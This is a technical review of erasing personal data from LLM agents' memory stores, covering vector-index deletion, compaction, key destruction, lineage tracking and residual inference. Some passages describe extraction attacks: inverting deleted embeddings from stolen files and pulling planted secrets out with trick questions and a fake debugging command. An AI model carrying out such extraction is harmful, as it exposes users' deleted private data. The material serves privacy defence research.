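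*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares three ways of deleting vectors by repeatedly replacing some of the contents of indexes of 500,000 vectors. Marking vectors as deleted was fastest, but searches became less accurate with every round. Removing vectors and their links reduced accuracy somewhat at first, but it then levelled off. Rebuilding the whole index gave the most accurate searches but was slow, especially when only a few vectors had to be deleted. If searches must be very accurate, the researchers recommend marking vectors and rebuilding just before accuracy falls below the target. That makes sense for a shop removing sold-out products, but Ana's diagnosis would stay in storage until search accuracy had fallen far enough to trigger a rebuild, regardless of when she asked for it to be erased.

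An agent's memory may not need such an index, since one user might have only a few thousand memories. Weaviate's *Vector index*, the documentation of a widely used vector database, recommends a "flat" index for small collections, such as separate ones for each customer. With a flat index, the database compares the query with every embedding, so no search depends on a deleted one. It may still take time to remove the deleted embedding's bytes from its files.

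### From the delete command to the disk

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 Wikipedia records in each of three systems, ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, and deleted 10% of them. In ChromaDB, they read all 500 deleted vectors back from the index file, practically unchanged. They conclude that deleted vectors survive in all three systems, but their evidence for FAISS and Weaviate is weaker. FAISS is a search library, and the index type they tested has no delete function, so the 500 vectors had never been removed from the index. In Weaviate, they couldn't extract any vectors and relied on the growth in disk use from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion. But disk use would also grow at first in a database that records deletions and cleans up later, and Weaviate documents a clean-up that starts every 300 seconds by default.

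Copies may exist outside the index file. According to the Chroma Cookbook's *Storage Layout*, a ChromaDB folder also contains an SQLite database with the text of each record. That database logs the text and embedding of every addition so that the software can repeat the operation after a crash. Newer versions can purge this log automatically.

Deleting a row from an SQLite database leaves "free" pages in the file, which can still contain the old text until the VACUUM command rebuilds the file. When Ameur and colleagues deleted their 35 planted secrets in the ordinary way, all 35 were still in the raw bytes of the files. Using only the embeddings, they could identify just 26, even when they only had to pick the real sentence from 100 nearly identical ones. Someone who steals the whole folder may therefore be able to read deleted text without inverting any embeddings. In a separate test of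 mem0, the researchers searched for memories about three secrets and deleted every match. No live memory still mentioned the secrets, but all three remained in mem0's files.

Chroma's *Vacuum* says that Chroma's version of the command blocks all reads and writes while it runs, and advises that it "does not need to be run regularly". A separate maintenance command, listed in the Chroma Cookbook, rebuilds the vector index. An operator who follows the usual advice might run neither command after Ana's request.

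### Waiting for compaction

Many databases eventually rewrite their files without the deleted records, a process called compaction. How soon this happens depends on what triggers it.

Qdrant cleans up a segment, which is one part of the collection, when the proportion of deleted records in it passes a threshold. With the documentation's example threshold of 20%, a segment of 50,000 embeddings would keep Ana's until the database had marked more than 10,000 as deleted. A second setting exempts segments below a minimum size. With the documentation's example minimum of 1,000, this clean-up never applies to a segment of 800.

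Other databases clean up deleted data on a timer. Weaviate removes deletion markers from its index every five minutes but takes longer to free the disk space. EVAi_Developer-1 reported on Weaviate's forum, in *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, that deleting large amounts of data had not reduced the storage in use. DudaNogueira replied that this was expected, because the database frees space only after several rounds of compaction. EVAi_Developer-1 added that Weaviate was still counting, and billing for, the vectors of deleted users.

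Pinecone, a hosted service, writes every change to a new file, and a clean-up program removes files that are no longer in use. The program runs every four hours on each part of the database and weekly across all parts, with a monthly search for files left behind by crashes. If a customer deletes an index or one of its namespaces, Pinecone keeps the data recoverable for 30 days. A provider that gives each user a namespace should tell anyone who closes an account about those 30 days. DataStax's *Deletes and tombstones* describes a database in which dropping a table removes its data immediately, although an operator can still restore it from a backup.

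Some systems remove deleted data from storage only as new data arrive. An older answer on Microsoft Learn describes Azure's search service this way and adds that deleted records have no fixed retention period. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, a search library used in many products, reclaims the space when it merges segments. If Maria stopped using an assistant built on such a system, and her memories had their own index, the deleted embedding might stay there indefinitely.

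These schedules exist to save space and keep searches fast, so a provider can't rely on them to erase data without undue delay. It could lower the thresholds, or collect a week's erasure requests and then force one clean-up for all of them.

Compaction may not undo every effect of a deleted embedding, because adding it also changed the links among its neighbours. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost Echoes* that this influence on searches survives deletion. They deleted records from a ChromaDB index of 500 invented people and compared the top five search results before and after. In 53 of 54 comparisons, the results shifted more than when they deleted a similar record. But the deleted record had always ranked first, while the similar one came from outside the top five, so only deleting the top-ranked record was bound to change the results. The shift also persisted after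 a full rebuild, which creates new links, so it probably reflects the record's absence rather than a remaining trace of it. The provider therefore has no strong reason to treat the shift as Ana's data.

### What someone with the files could learn

The attack in *Ghost Vectors* requires read access to the database's files. Administrators have this access, and an outsider could get it from badly configured cloud storage or a stolen backup. Copying one index file is enough and leaves no trace in the database's query log. Chakraborttii and colleagues estimate that a single graphics processor could turn a million embeddings back into approximate text in under nine hours.

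The attack described earlier recovered some names and places from biographies but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Both sets of embeddings were intact, but the inversion software had been trained only on Wikipedia. The researchers then trained it on medical texts, including some from the same collection of notes. This raised the ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording, from 0.005 to 0.077. A more thorough search for candidate texts raised it to 0.232 on the notes they retained.

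When Chakraborttii and colleagues added so much random noise to Wikipedia embeddings that no meaning remained, the software still scored about 0.073, because any fluent English shares some words with the original. Compared with that baseline, the 0.207 for ordinary deleted embeddings is a real but modest recovery, and the first improvement on medical notes may not mean much.

The embedding model also matters more than the researchers suggest. They conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which model made the embeddings, based on a test with three other models that all gave exactly the same score of 0.190. The test appears to have used those models only to judge texts that the software had already reconstructed from the original model's embeddings. With embeddings from an OpenAI model, the score was just 0.020. A thief who finds embeddings without text would therefore have to identify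 the model and get inversion software that works on it. This gives some protection today, but better software could later recover text from an old copy of the file.

### A requirement that isn't in the guidelines

Chakraborttii and colleagues also cite the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) as requiring erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" and to include backups. The guidelines contain no such requirement. They cover only requests that search engines remove links from the results for a person's name. According to the guidelines, such a request leaves the data in the search engine's index and cache, and full erasure there is necessary only in exceptional cases.

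The GDPR itself supports the case against soft deletion, even without those guidelines. Its storage limitation principle applies to whatever the provider still stores, and a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Soft deletion would probably also fail the Austrian authority's test of disproportionate effort, since in ChromaDB a single call to the underlying library returned the deleted embeddings. Regulators accept some delay in erasing data from backups.

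### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure removes the need to find every copy of a record. The software encrypts each record before writing it to disk and stores the key elsewhere. When Ana requests erasure, the software destroys the key. Copies of the encrypted embedding may remain in the index and backups, but nobody can read them without the key.

The provider has to choose how many memories each key covers. One key for all of Maria's memories is ideal if she closes her account, but for Ana's request, the software would have to re-encrypt everything else under a new key before deleting the old one. If the provider used a new key every month, the software would have to re-encrypt only the other memories from the same month. A key for each memory avoids this work but requires as many keys as there are memories.

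Software can calculate all those keys from one small secret. In a tree with eight leaves, for example, each leaf is the key to one record. Anyone who knows the value at a fork can calculate everything below it, but nothing above or beside it. The provider initially stores only the value at the root. To erase record 3, it replaces that value with three others: one for records 1 and 2, one for record 4, and one for records 5 to 8. The software can then calculate every key except the one to record 3. Ameur and colleagues use a tree with 32 levels, and after 100 deletions their secret still took up less than 100 kilobytes.

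Discarding an encryption key makes backups unreadable only if the software encrypted the data before copying them. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory when they first store it. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a defence called "epoch key rotation". In the test, the software encrypted the 500 vectors after deleting them and then discarded the key. This protects the current file, but the previous night's backup would still contain the unencrypted vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't protect vectors someone has already extracted.

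The system also issues a signed receipt for each deletion. An auditor can use the receipt to check that the provider recorded a key change at a certain time, but not to confirm that no copy of the old key survives.

Keys can survive in several ways:

- If the software keeps its keys in an SQLite database, a deleted key can remain in a free page just as deleted text can. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend storing keys in dedicated security hardware, or overwriting them before deletion.
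- A nightly backup that includes the key store preserves the key along with the data. The provider can't simply stop backing up its keys, because losing them would make every user's memories unreadable. It could keep the keys in two hardware modules and delete from both, or keep backups of the keys for only a few days. In the second case, older backups of the data become unreadable once those few days have passed.

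Unencrypted copies of the text can also survive. To search embeddings by similarity, the software normally decrypts them in working memory, and a log or history file may record the text. Ameur and colleagues had to change mem0 so that it no longer wrote its unencrypted history to disk. Their security proof doesn't cover what is in working memory at the moment of deletion.

### What each method costs

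Chakraborttii and colleagues took 2.5 milliseconds to encrypt 500 deleted vectors and discard the key, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index. After encryption, searches found only 90.4% of the correct top ten results, because the encrypted vectors stayed in the index but could no longer guide searches. The links between vectors also remained, and they show which live memories were most similar to a deleted one. If Ana's encrypted embedding is linked to three memories about hospitals, someone could guess its subject. The researchers therefore recommend a second step that links the deleted vector's neighbours directly to each other, bypassing the deleted vector.

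They reject rebuilding the index because it doesn't help if an attacker has already copied it. Their own method has the same weakness, because it encrypts the vectors only after deletion.

Ameur and colleagues avoid the graph by storing embeddings in small encrypted blocks, which the software decrypts in memory and searches one after another. When someone deletes a memory, the software rebuilds only the affected blocks. Their prototype, which also links the keys of related memories, took 9 milliseconds to process a deletion from a store of a million objects. Searching that store took 326 milliseconds, but a search took 2 milliseconds with 10,000 objects, which is closer to the size of one person's store.

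The easiest way to remove an embedding from backups is to let them expire, but late compaction of the live index can delay this by months. Suppose the provider copies its database files every night and keeps each copy for 90 days. If it compacts the index on 20 May, the last copy with Ana's embedding is from 19 May and expires on 17 August. If the database doesn't reach its compaction threshold until 8 August, the last such copy is from 7 August and expires on 5 November. A backup that exports only live records would avoid this delay.

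| Method | Embedding in the live index | Embedding in older backups | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as deleted | Stays on disk | Readable | Almost no time, but it erases nothing |
| Compact or rebuild the index | Removed | Readable until the backup expires | 2.25 seconds in the test by Chakraborttii and colleagues |
| Let backups expire | Unaffected | Removed at the end of the retention period | Restoring one too early brings the data back |
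| Encrypt after deletion and discard the key | Unreadable | Readable until the backup expires | 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, but less accurate searches |
| Encrypt from the start and destroy the key | Unreadable | Unreadable, if no copy of the key survives | Careful key management, and slower searches in large stores |

A provider building a new assistant should encrypt memories from the start. It should still compact its index and let backups expire, because removing the encrypted data limits the damage if someone later finds a key. An existing service can't encrypt old backups without rewriting them, so it will usually have to wait for them to expire. It can at least compact the live index as soon as it grants Ana's request, and tell her the date the last readable backup will be gone.

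## Deleting the summaries and facts derived from a conversation

Even if every record the provider deletes on 20 May leaves the disk or becomes unreadable, the provider still has to know which records to delete. Maria's message is easy to find, but the database links it to the fact, the summary and the profile entry derived from it only if the software recorded the model's input when it generated them.

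### What survives when only the message goes

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on 50 long chat histories. The researchers planted canaries, invented secrets hidden in test data to see whether they can be recovered later. Each was a "private session token" with a random code such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. The agent condensed the chats into key facts. The researchers then removed each canary in one of five ways and tried to extract it with direct questions, indirect questions and a fake debugging command. The last column gives the results for the model Gemma 3 12B.

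| Deletion mode | Original text | Derived facts | Canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Original only | Canary removed, old embedding kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Original, then new summary | Canary removed, new embedding | Model rewrites them from the cleaned text | 0% |
| Full purge | Canary removed, new embedding | Canary removed, new embedding, empty records dropped | 0% |
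| Redaction | "[REDACTED]" in place of the canary | "[REDACTED]" in place of the canary | 0% |

Deleting only the original was no better than doing nothing. The figure was 22% with GPT-4o-mini and 19% when Gemma wrote one-sentence summaries instead of key facts.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the software knew the exact code it had to remove and the test counted only exact copies. A method that cleaned every record was almost certain to pass. With 50 histories, a zero is also compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real requests concern facts that a model can paraphrase, and their test can't detect paraphrases. For example, redaction would remove the word "epilepsy" from Maria's records but leave "prefers hotels near hospitals".

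The 20% isn't a general rate either, because it depends on which details the writing model selects. A random code is easy to leave out of a summary, yet when Ameur and colleagues planted door codes and similar secrets, a model with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of 71 exactly into derived memories. A diagnosis that affects the choice of hotel would probably survive summarising at least as often.

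*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) checked that such leaks come from the deleted record. It compared an agent that had received a secret, summarised it and then had the original deleted with an otherwise identical agent that had never received the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. The summaries were made by joining the original records together, and the deletion left them unchanged, so they always contained the secret. When the first agent failed to produce it, the cause was therefore the model or the scoring of its answers.

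### Asking the assistant to forget

Many users would type "forget that my sister has epilepsy" into the chat. The GDPR prescribes no form for erasure requests, so that sentence may well count as one. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such requests, using BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 invented users and 135 forget requests. Some requests concern a single fact, and others a combination of facts, a whole category such as medical information, a period of time, or a conclusion that the user never stated. The rest replace an old fact with a new one.

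None of the six memory systems completed more than 1.5% of the requests, which is two out of 135. Most completed none.

A system that never stored a fact would appear to forget it perfectly. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues made two versions of each dialogue, identical except that the control version has small talk in place of the request to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can still state that fact after the control dialogue.

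To complete a request, a system must remember the fact in the control version, stop revealing it after the request, and resist five kinds of trick question. It must also keep three unrelated facts and be able to learn a similar new one. Each request has about 15 questions, so a system with an independent 80% chance of answering each one correctly would complete only 3.5% of requests. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the overall completion rate.

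| Memory system and language model | Remembers the fact if not asked to forget | Forgets it on request | Keeps unrelated facts | Resists trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| SimpleMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
| A-MEM, GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
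| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |

Mem0 had the more common failure, leaking. It stored the facts well but usually repeated them word for word after the user had asked it to forget them. LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna deleted too much, including a street address that no request had mentioned. Its 20% score for unrelated facts overstates the problem because it also counts facts the system never stored. In the control dialogues, LangMem remembered only half of the facts it should have.

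Most requests fail because the system never changes the stored records in response. A simple search-based memory has no way to delete anything, so it stores the request like any other message. If Maria's request names the diagnosis, the memory then holds another copy of it. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. Systems did best at replacing one fact with another, but they often still gave the old value when asked trick questions.

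The dialogues in BEMULA are synthetic, and a provider's staff could use a delete function instead of relying on the chat. But deleted information has also resurfaced in commercial products. In a demonstration by Ohrimenko, Copilot removed a sensitive fact from its saved memories and then mentioned it again, because the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's later replies still revealed the location.

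### Recording what each memory came from

Software can reliably delete the memories derived from a conversation only if it has recorded what each memory was derived from. *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, a 2012 database paper, describes how to propagate a deletion through such a record. The method removes any result that needed the deleted item but keeps results that can still be derived another way.

That works because a database operation has known inputs and a known effect. A language model does not reliably identify which parts of its prompt it used, so Ameur and colleagues use what they call the sound rule, which treats everything in the prompt as a parent of the memory the model writes. The memory "Likes small museums" counts as a descendant of Maria's remark about epilepsy if that remark was also in the prompt.

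The argument for the rule is that if a memory isn't a descendant of Maria's message, neither the message nor any of its descendants was in the prompt when the model wrote that memory. The model could draw only on other records, its own weights and chance, so nothing in the memory can have come from the message. The guarantee doesn't cover what the model already knew, what Maria repeated in another message, or what someone copied out of the system before the request.

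One objection to the sound rule is that it deletes many harmless memories. Ameur and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that counted only the three items in the prompt closest in meaning to the new memory. With a small writing model and 35 planted secrets, the narrower rule erased 56 records, compared with 526 under the sound rule, but it left the topics of three secrets readable. With the larger model, it left the topics of 13 of 71 secrets readable.

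*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) proposes giving each dependency a weight. This is a compromise between treating every link as certain, which deletes too much, and ignoring weak links, which is risky because many of them together can reveal the deleted information. The approach would suit agent memory well if anyone could measure the weights. Similarity in meaning is a poor substitute, since "prefers hotels near hospitals" may be closer to a dozen remarks about hotels than to the remark about epilepsy it was derived from. For health data, the provider should treat every link as certain and find another way to limit excess deletion.

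### One key for the message and its descendants

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, combines this rule with encryption. The key to a source record is simply its value in the key tree described earlier. For a derived memory, Linera mixes the record's own value with the keys of all its parents. Leaving out the other messages in each prompt, Maria's keys look like this, where `T` is a value from the tree and `H` is a one-way mixing function:

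```
key(message) = T(message)
key(fact)    = H( key(message), T(fact) )
key(summary) = H( key(message), T(summary) )
key(profile) = H( key(summary), key(Porto message), T(profile) )
```

To erase the message, the software removes `T(message)` from the tree. It can then no longer calculate `key(message)`, so it can't calculate the keys to the fact or the summary. Without the key to the summary, it can't calculate the key to the profile entry either. All four become unreadable at once, including any copies in backups, so nobody has to find those copies. Because each derived memory also has its own value in the tree, the provider can delete a mistaken profile entry without affecting the message.

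The encrypted blocks that hold the embeddings work the same way, because each block's key is derived from the keys of everything in it. The software must therefore decrypt the affected blocks before it erases a record.

In the largest test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote memories from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets. The attacker then had every file and all current keys. A secret counted as leaked if the attacker found its exact text, found its topic in a derived memory, or could use embeddings to pick the right sentence out of 100 similar ones.

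| Method of deletion | Secrets leaked, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each record, without lineage | 67 |
| Linera with the narrower rule | 13 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 |

Encryption without lineage hardly helped, because the model's own copies were still readable. The zero in the last row follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the code implements it correctly. The lineage record isn't encrypted, so a thief could see that a deleted record had, say, three descendants, but not what any of them contained.

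Ameur and colleagues also connected Linera to mem0, whose ordinary delete function had left secrets in its files. With Linera, the attacker found no secrets. But mem0 included ten recent messages in each prompt, so Linera treated almost everything written after a secret as derived from it. Erasing two of six messages left only one of 11 memories. In a run with 60 messages, only three of 130 memories remained.

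### How many memories a deletion removes

How much else disappears depends mainly on how many messages stand behind each memory. If a memory comes from *f* messages, directly or through older summaries, and users delete each message with probability *p*, the memory survives only if they delete none of the *f*:

chance of survival = (1 − *p*)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving. The chance falls to 37% for a memory written from 100 messages and 13% for one written from 200.

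A summary can easily depend on many messages. The software in this test showed the model a whole session and the three most similar earlier memories, which had come from other sessions and older memories. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average derived memory depended on 181.5 messages, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories. When the same model instead extracted facts from windows of four messages, without seeing older memories, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them.

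The correct method is to calculate the chance of loss for each memory and then average the results. Ameur and colleagues did this and predicted a loss of 77.2%. Putting the average *f* of 181.5 straight into the formula gives 84%, well above the measured figure, because memories with few sources are much more likely to survive than the average suggests. For example, suppose one memory has three source messages and another has 360, so that the average is again 181.5. At a deletion rate of 1%, their chances of survival are 97% and 3%, so the average loss is only 50%. The remaining gap between the predicted 77.2% and the measured loss may be chance, since the researchers made only three random selections of messages to delete, and memories that share sources disappear together.

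A single deletion request can also cause a large loss of derived memories. In an earlier run with a smaller model, each conversation produced an average of 193 derived memories, and deleting one message erased 58.

### Rewriting what was lost

Most of those 58 memories would have had nothing to do with the deleted message. The software can restore them by re-derivation, which means collecting the surviving messages from each affected session, having the model summarise them again and recording the new lineage. The new memories can't contain the deleted information, because it was not in the prompt.

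The table shows how deleting 1% of messages affected answers. Ameur and colleagues scored 1,323 questions whose evidence survived the deletion. They used F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, with a maximum of 100.

| How the model wrote memories | Before deletion | After deletion | After re-derivation | Sessions or windows rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
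| From whole sessions and earlier memories | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 169 |
| From windows of four messages | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 57 |

Re-derivation worked even after 10% of messages were deleted and no memories written from whole sessions survived. The score fell to 2.0, then rose again to 27.3 after 27 minutes on one graphics processor.

Small windows gave better answers and smaller losses, but they have two drawbacks. With small windows, the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets exactly, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions, so small windows without lineage make leaks slightly worse. A model that sees only four messages also can't connect one conversation with another. It would never have turned the Lisbon summary into "prefers hotels near hospitals" during the Porto session. That protects Ana, but the assistant would also miss patterns that a user wants it to notice. The tests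 used fairly small models, and a stronger one might handle long sessions better.

Re-derivation also matters legally. A provider that erased 127 of Maria's 130 memories because of one remark, without re-deriving any of them, could face the same complaint as the company in the Austrian case on partial deletion.

But a model can rewrite a summary only if the messages still exist, and under the retention schedule suggested earlier, they are deleted after 30 days unless the user keeps the chat. Routine expiry is also a problem for Linera, because destroying a message's key after 30 days would make every summary and preference written from that message unreadable on the same day. The provider could delete expired messages in the ordinary way and destroy keys only for erasure requests, but expired messages would then remain readable in older backups. Alternatively, it could regularly re-encrypt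 everything that remains under new keys. This took about a minute for a million records, but it makes all the older backups useless.

### Keeping prompts small

Ohrimenko applies the same rule about prompts in DeLLM, a system that manages a chat's history. Assistants usually include the most recent messages in every prompt. Under the rule, each reply then descends from the one before, so deleting an early message would require deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM instead gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one. On a deletion request, it removes the matching messages and all their descendants.

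In a test with 100 invented users, a model with an ordinary memory still answered at least 96% of questions about facts it had been told to remove. With DeLLM, it answered 2.5% of them, close to its rate when guessing, and it answered questions about the remaining facts as well as before.

A provider without lineage might instead delete every message similar in meaning to the request. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented users. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a search so broad that correct answers about the remaining facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

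Showing the model less lowered its accuracy on another set of long conversations, from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another. DeLLM guarantees only that the model no longer sees the deleted messages. It leaves old files and backups to the storage system.

### Withdrawing first, repairing later

Rewriting takes time, and the assistant may go on using the old memories until it is finished. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, address this with a strict order of steps:

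1. The software finds every descendant of the deleted record and blocks all of them at once.
2. It works out which ones it could rebuild from what remains.
3. It chooses the ones worth rebuilding. Each has a value *w* and a cost *c*, and the software maximises the total of *w* − λ*c*, where λ sets how much cost matters. It may choose a memory only if it also rebuilds any affected memories that this one needs.
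4. It rebuilds them in order, so that a summary comes before a profile entry based on it.
5. It tests each new version and unblocks only those that pass.

Blocking first also fits the EDPB's advice to restrict data while a request is pending, and would let the provider take a week to do the rewriting.

Zhao and colleagues report that six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected memories usable after a deletion, correction or change of software, while MemoRepair left none. They also report that MemoRepair recovered 91% to 94% of the memories that a full repair would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. After deletions, even a full repair recovered only 24.6% of candidate memories in a benchmark of agents using software tools, and 5.5% in one with longer tasks. Many records there were stored results that could not be recalculated without the deleted input. Conversation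 summaries are easier to rebuild because the remaining messages usually contain enough to write a new one.

The zero result also depends on a complete lineage record. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are about what one would expect if the software could reach each memory only by following a chain of about 19 links with none missing. A provider therefore can't rely on a lineage record that is only mostly complete. If a single tool reads memories without recording that it did, deletion could miss everything derived through that tool. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still lists the reliability of this kind of deletion across different memory systems as an open question.

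### As if the agent had never seen it

An agent in the middle of a task also holds information outside its long-term memory, including the conversation so far, unfinished plans and a cache of intermediate calculations that lets the model avoid rereading everything. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding standard, called execution-state unlearning, for deleting information from this running state. After a deletion, the agent should behave exactly like a copy that never received the information.

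After the long-term record was deleted, the agent leaked the information in the running session as often as it did without any deletion, in 86% to 100% of cases depending on the test. Telling the agent to forget reduced leaks on ordinary questions, but it revealed the information every time when the researchers tried six different ways of asking.

In another test, particularly relevant to Maria's profile, a user ruled out one of two similar suppliers and then withdrew that preference. Yao and colleagues deleted the original statement but kept the agent's own notes. The agent never mentioned the preference again, yet it avoided the supplier in 80% of cases, compared with 32% for an agent that had never been given the preference. A travel assistant could likewise stop mentioning epilepsy but keep choosing hotels near hospitals. A provider that only searched the assistant's answers for the word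 "epilepsy" would conclude that the deletion had worked.

Yao and colleagues propose returning to the moment just before the information arrived and running the session again without it. If the session has *T* steps and the information arrived at step τ, this takes *T* − τ + 1 steps. For a remark at step 31 of 40, the software repeats ten steps. For one at step 2, it repeats 39, only one fewer than a full restart. They prove that no exact method can always use fewer steps. In their tests, where the information usually arrived late, the replayed agent matched one restarted from the beginning, and the software reprocessed 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

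The proof assumes that everything that happened later would have happened anyway. This is reasonable for a weather report, but what a user says in a conversation depends on the assistant's replies. Maria would not have asked about a hotel's breakfast if the assistant had not suggested that hotel, which is near a hospital. A replay also cannot undo a booking or unsend an email. The provider would have to keep a full record of the session for as long as it wanted to be able to replay it. The method is therefore most useful while a session is still in progress, for example if Maria changes her mind a few minutes after mentioning Ana.

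| Method | What happens to affected memories | Protection if someone steals old files | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linera | They become unreadable, and a model can rewrite them | Yes | Long prompts make each deletion very broad |
| DeLLM | The software deletes them from the chat history | Not by itself | The model sees only a few earlier messages |
| MemoRepair | The software blocks them and rebuilds those worth the cost | Not by itself | A few missing links leave many memories in use |
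| Execution-state unlearning | The software reruns the session without the information | Not by itself | It can't know what the user would have said instead |

### Maria's five items

The provider can combine these methods. Suppose its assistant uses Linera, and Maria chose to keep the Lisbon chat, so the messages still exist on 20 May.

The provider first lists everything derived from Maria's message and blocks it all, along with the message. The list includes the fact, the summary, the profile entry and the assistant's replies, one of which may read "Since Ana has epilepsy, I looked for hotels near a hospital." The list also shows that the profile entry came from a summary containing Ana's diagnosis, which was hard to tell from the text alone. If the provider wants someone to check the list, it should ask Maria rather than Ana, because the list would reveal Maria's plans to Ana.

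Next, the software stores a new source record to preserve Maria's travel plans, which were in the same message and which nobody asked the provider to delete. This record is a copy of the message without the remark about Ana's health. The software should cut the remark out rather than have a model rephrase the message, because the new wording might still hint at it. Maria or an employee should confirm that the copy contains no trace of the remark before the software destroys the key to the original.

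Finally, the model rewrites the summary and any harmless facts, using the clean copy and Maria's other messages. Some of those messages may need editing too, for instance if she later wrote "the second hotel is too far from the hospital". Before the assistant uses the new summary and facts, the provider can test them as BEMULA does, by asking about Ana's health in several ways and checking that the assistant still knows which museums Maria likes.

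| Item | What the provider does | What Maria has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Destroys the key to the original and deletes it | A copy with the travel plans but no diagnosis |
| Fact: "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy" | Erases it with the message | Nothing |
| Summary: "Planning Lisbon trip with sister, who has epilepsy" | Erases it and has the model write a new one | "Planning Lisbon trip with sister" |
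| Profile: "Prefers hotels near hospitals" | Erases it | Nothing, unless she states the preference herself |
| Embeddings | Rebuilds the affected blocks of the index | New embeddings of the remaining and rewritten texts |

A provider that never recorded lineage can't produce the list, but it can narrow the search by date. Maria first mentioned the epilepsy on 1 April, so only memories written for her since then can have come from that message. For a user who joined a few months ago, rewriting all of those memories from the surviving messages may be quicker than deciding which lines are connected to Ana.

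## What deletion leaves behind in other records and in model weights

With a complete lineage record, the provider can trace every memory written from Maria's message. The record does not identify other messages that Maria typed herself, even if they point to the same diagnosis. Suppose the Lisbon chat also contains three ordinary requests.

| Record | What Maria asked for | What else could explain it |
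|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | A stop on the first morning so that Ana can collect her lamotrigine | Doctors also prescribe this drug for bipolar disorder |
| Drive | Cancelling the hire car, because Ana may not drive until October | An eye operation, or a court's driving ban |
| Clinic | Picking Ana up at 14 Garden Street, the address of a neurology clinic | Migraine, or a job at the clinic |

None of these messages mentions epilepsy, but any two of them together make it the most likely explanation. If the provider erases the original remark and everything derived from it, the assistant can still infer the diagnosis from the other three messages. Even an agent that behaved exactly as if it had never received the remark could do so. The model could also reintroduce the diagnosis when it rewrites the Lisbon summary from the surviving messages.

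### How often a deleted secret survives

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's memory still reveals after a deletion. They wrote 456 secrets by hand and hid them in 15 fictional conversations, each with about 2,900 messages spread over one to three months. One secret is that a company has hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. For each secret, at least one message states it outright and about eight others support it without stating it. No single supporting message gave a secret away, but a model that read all of them together identified 96–99% of the secrets.

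The test is a multiple-choice question with four options. The model may decline to answer, and it has to choose correctly with the options in two different orders. Zhang and colleagues ask the question in two ways:

- **Native recovery** is the share of secrets the assistant gets right using its own memory search.
- **Residual recovery** is the share the same model gets right when the researchers skip the search and hand it every surviving record connected to the secret.

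The ranges below cover five memory designs, each with four language models.

| What the software deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The messages that state the secret, and everything derived from them | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages most similar to the deletion request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Also ten messages that a model chose from the twenty most similar (instead of the top ten) | 4–33% | 39–76% |

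The two scores can differ widely. In a design that retrieves whole sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash answered only 4.2% of the questions after the last kind of deletion, but 54.2% when given the surviving records. A provider that tested this assistant only by questioning it would have missed at least (54.2 − 4.2) / 54.2, or 92%, of the secrets that the model could still recover. The assistant had trouble finding the evidence, but a differently worded question might retrieve it, and an employee might find it by reading the files. Improving the search could also make the assistant recall something it had apparently forgotten.

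Residual recovery overstates how easily an outsider could recover a deleted secret. Zhang and colleagues selected the relevant records for the model, whereas a curious employee would have to find about eight messages among thousands. The model also only had to pick the right answer from four options. Every secret in the study was designed to leave traces in other records, and the researchers acknowledge that only studies of deployed assistants can establish how often real secrets do.

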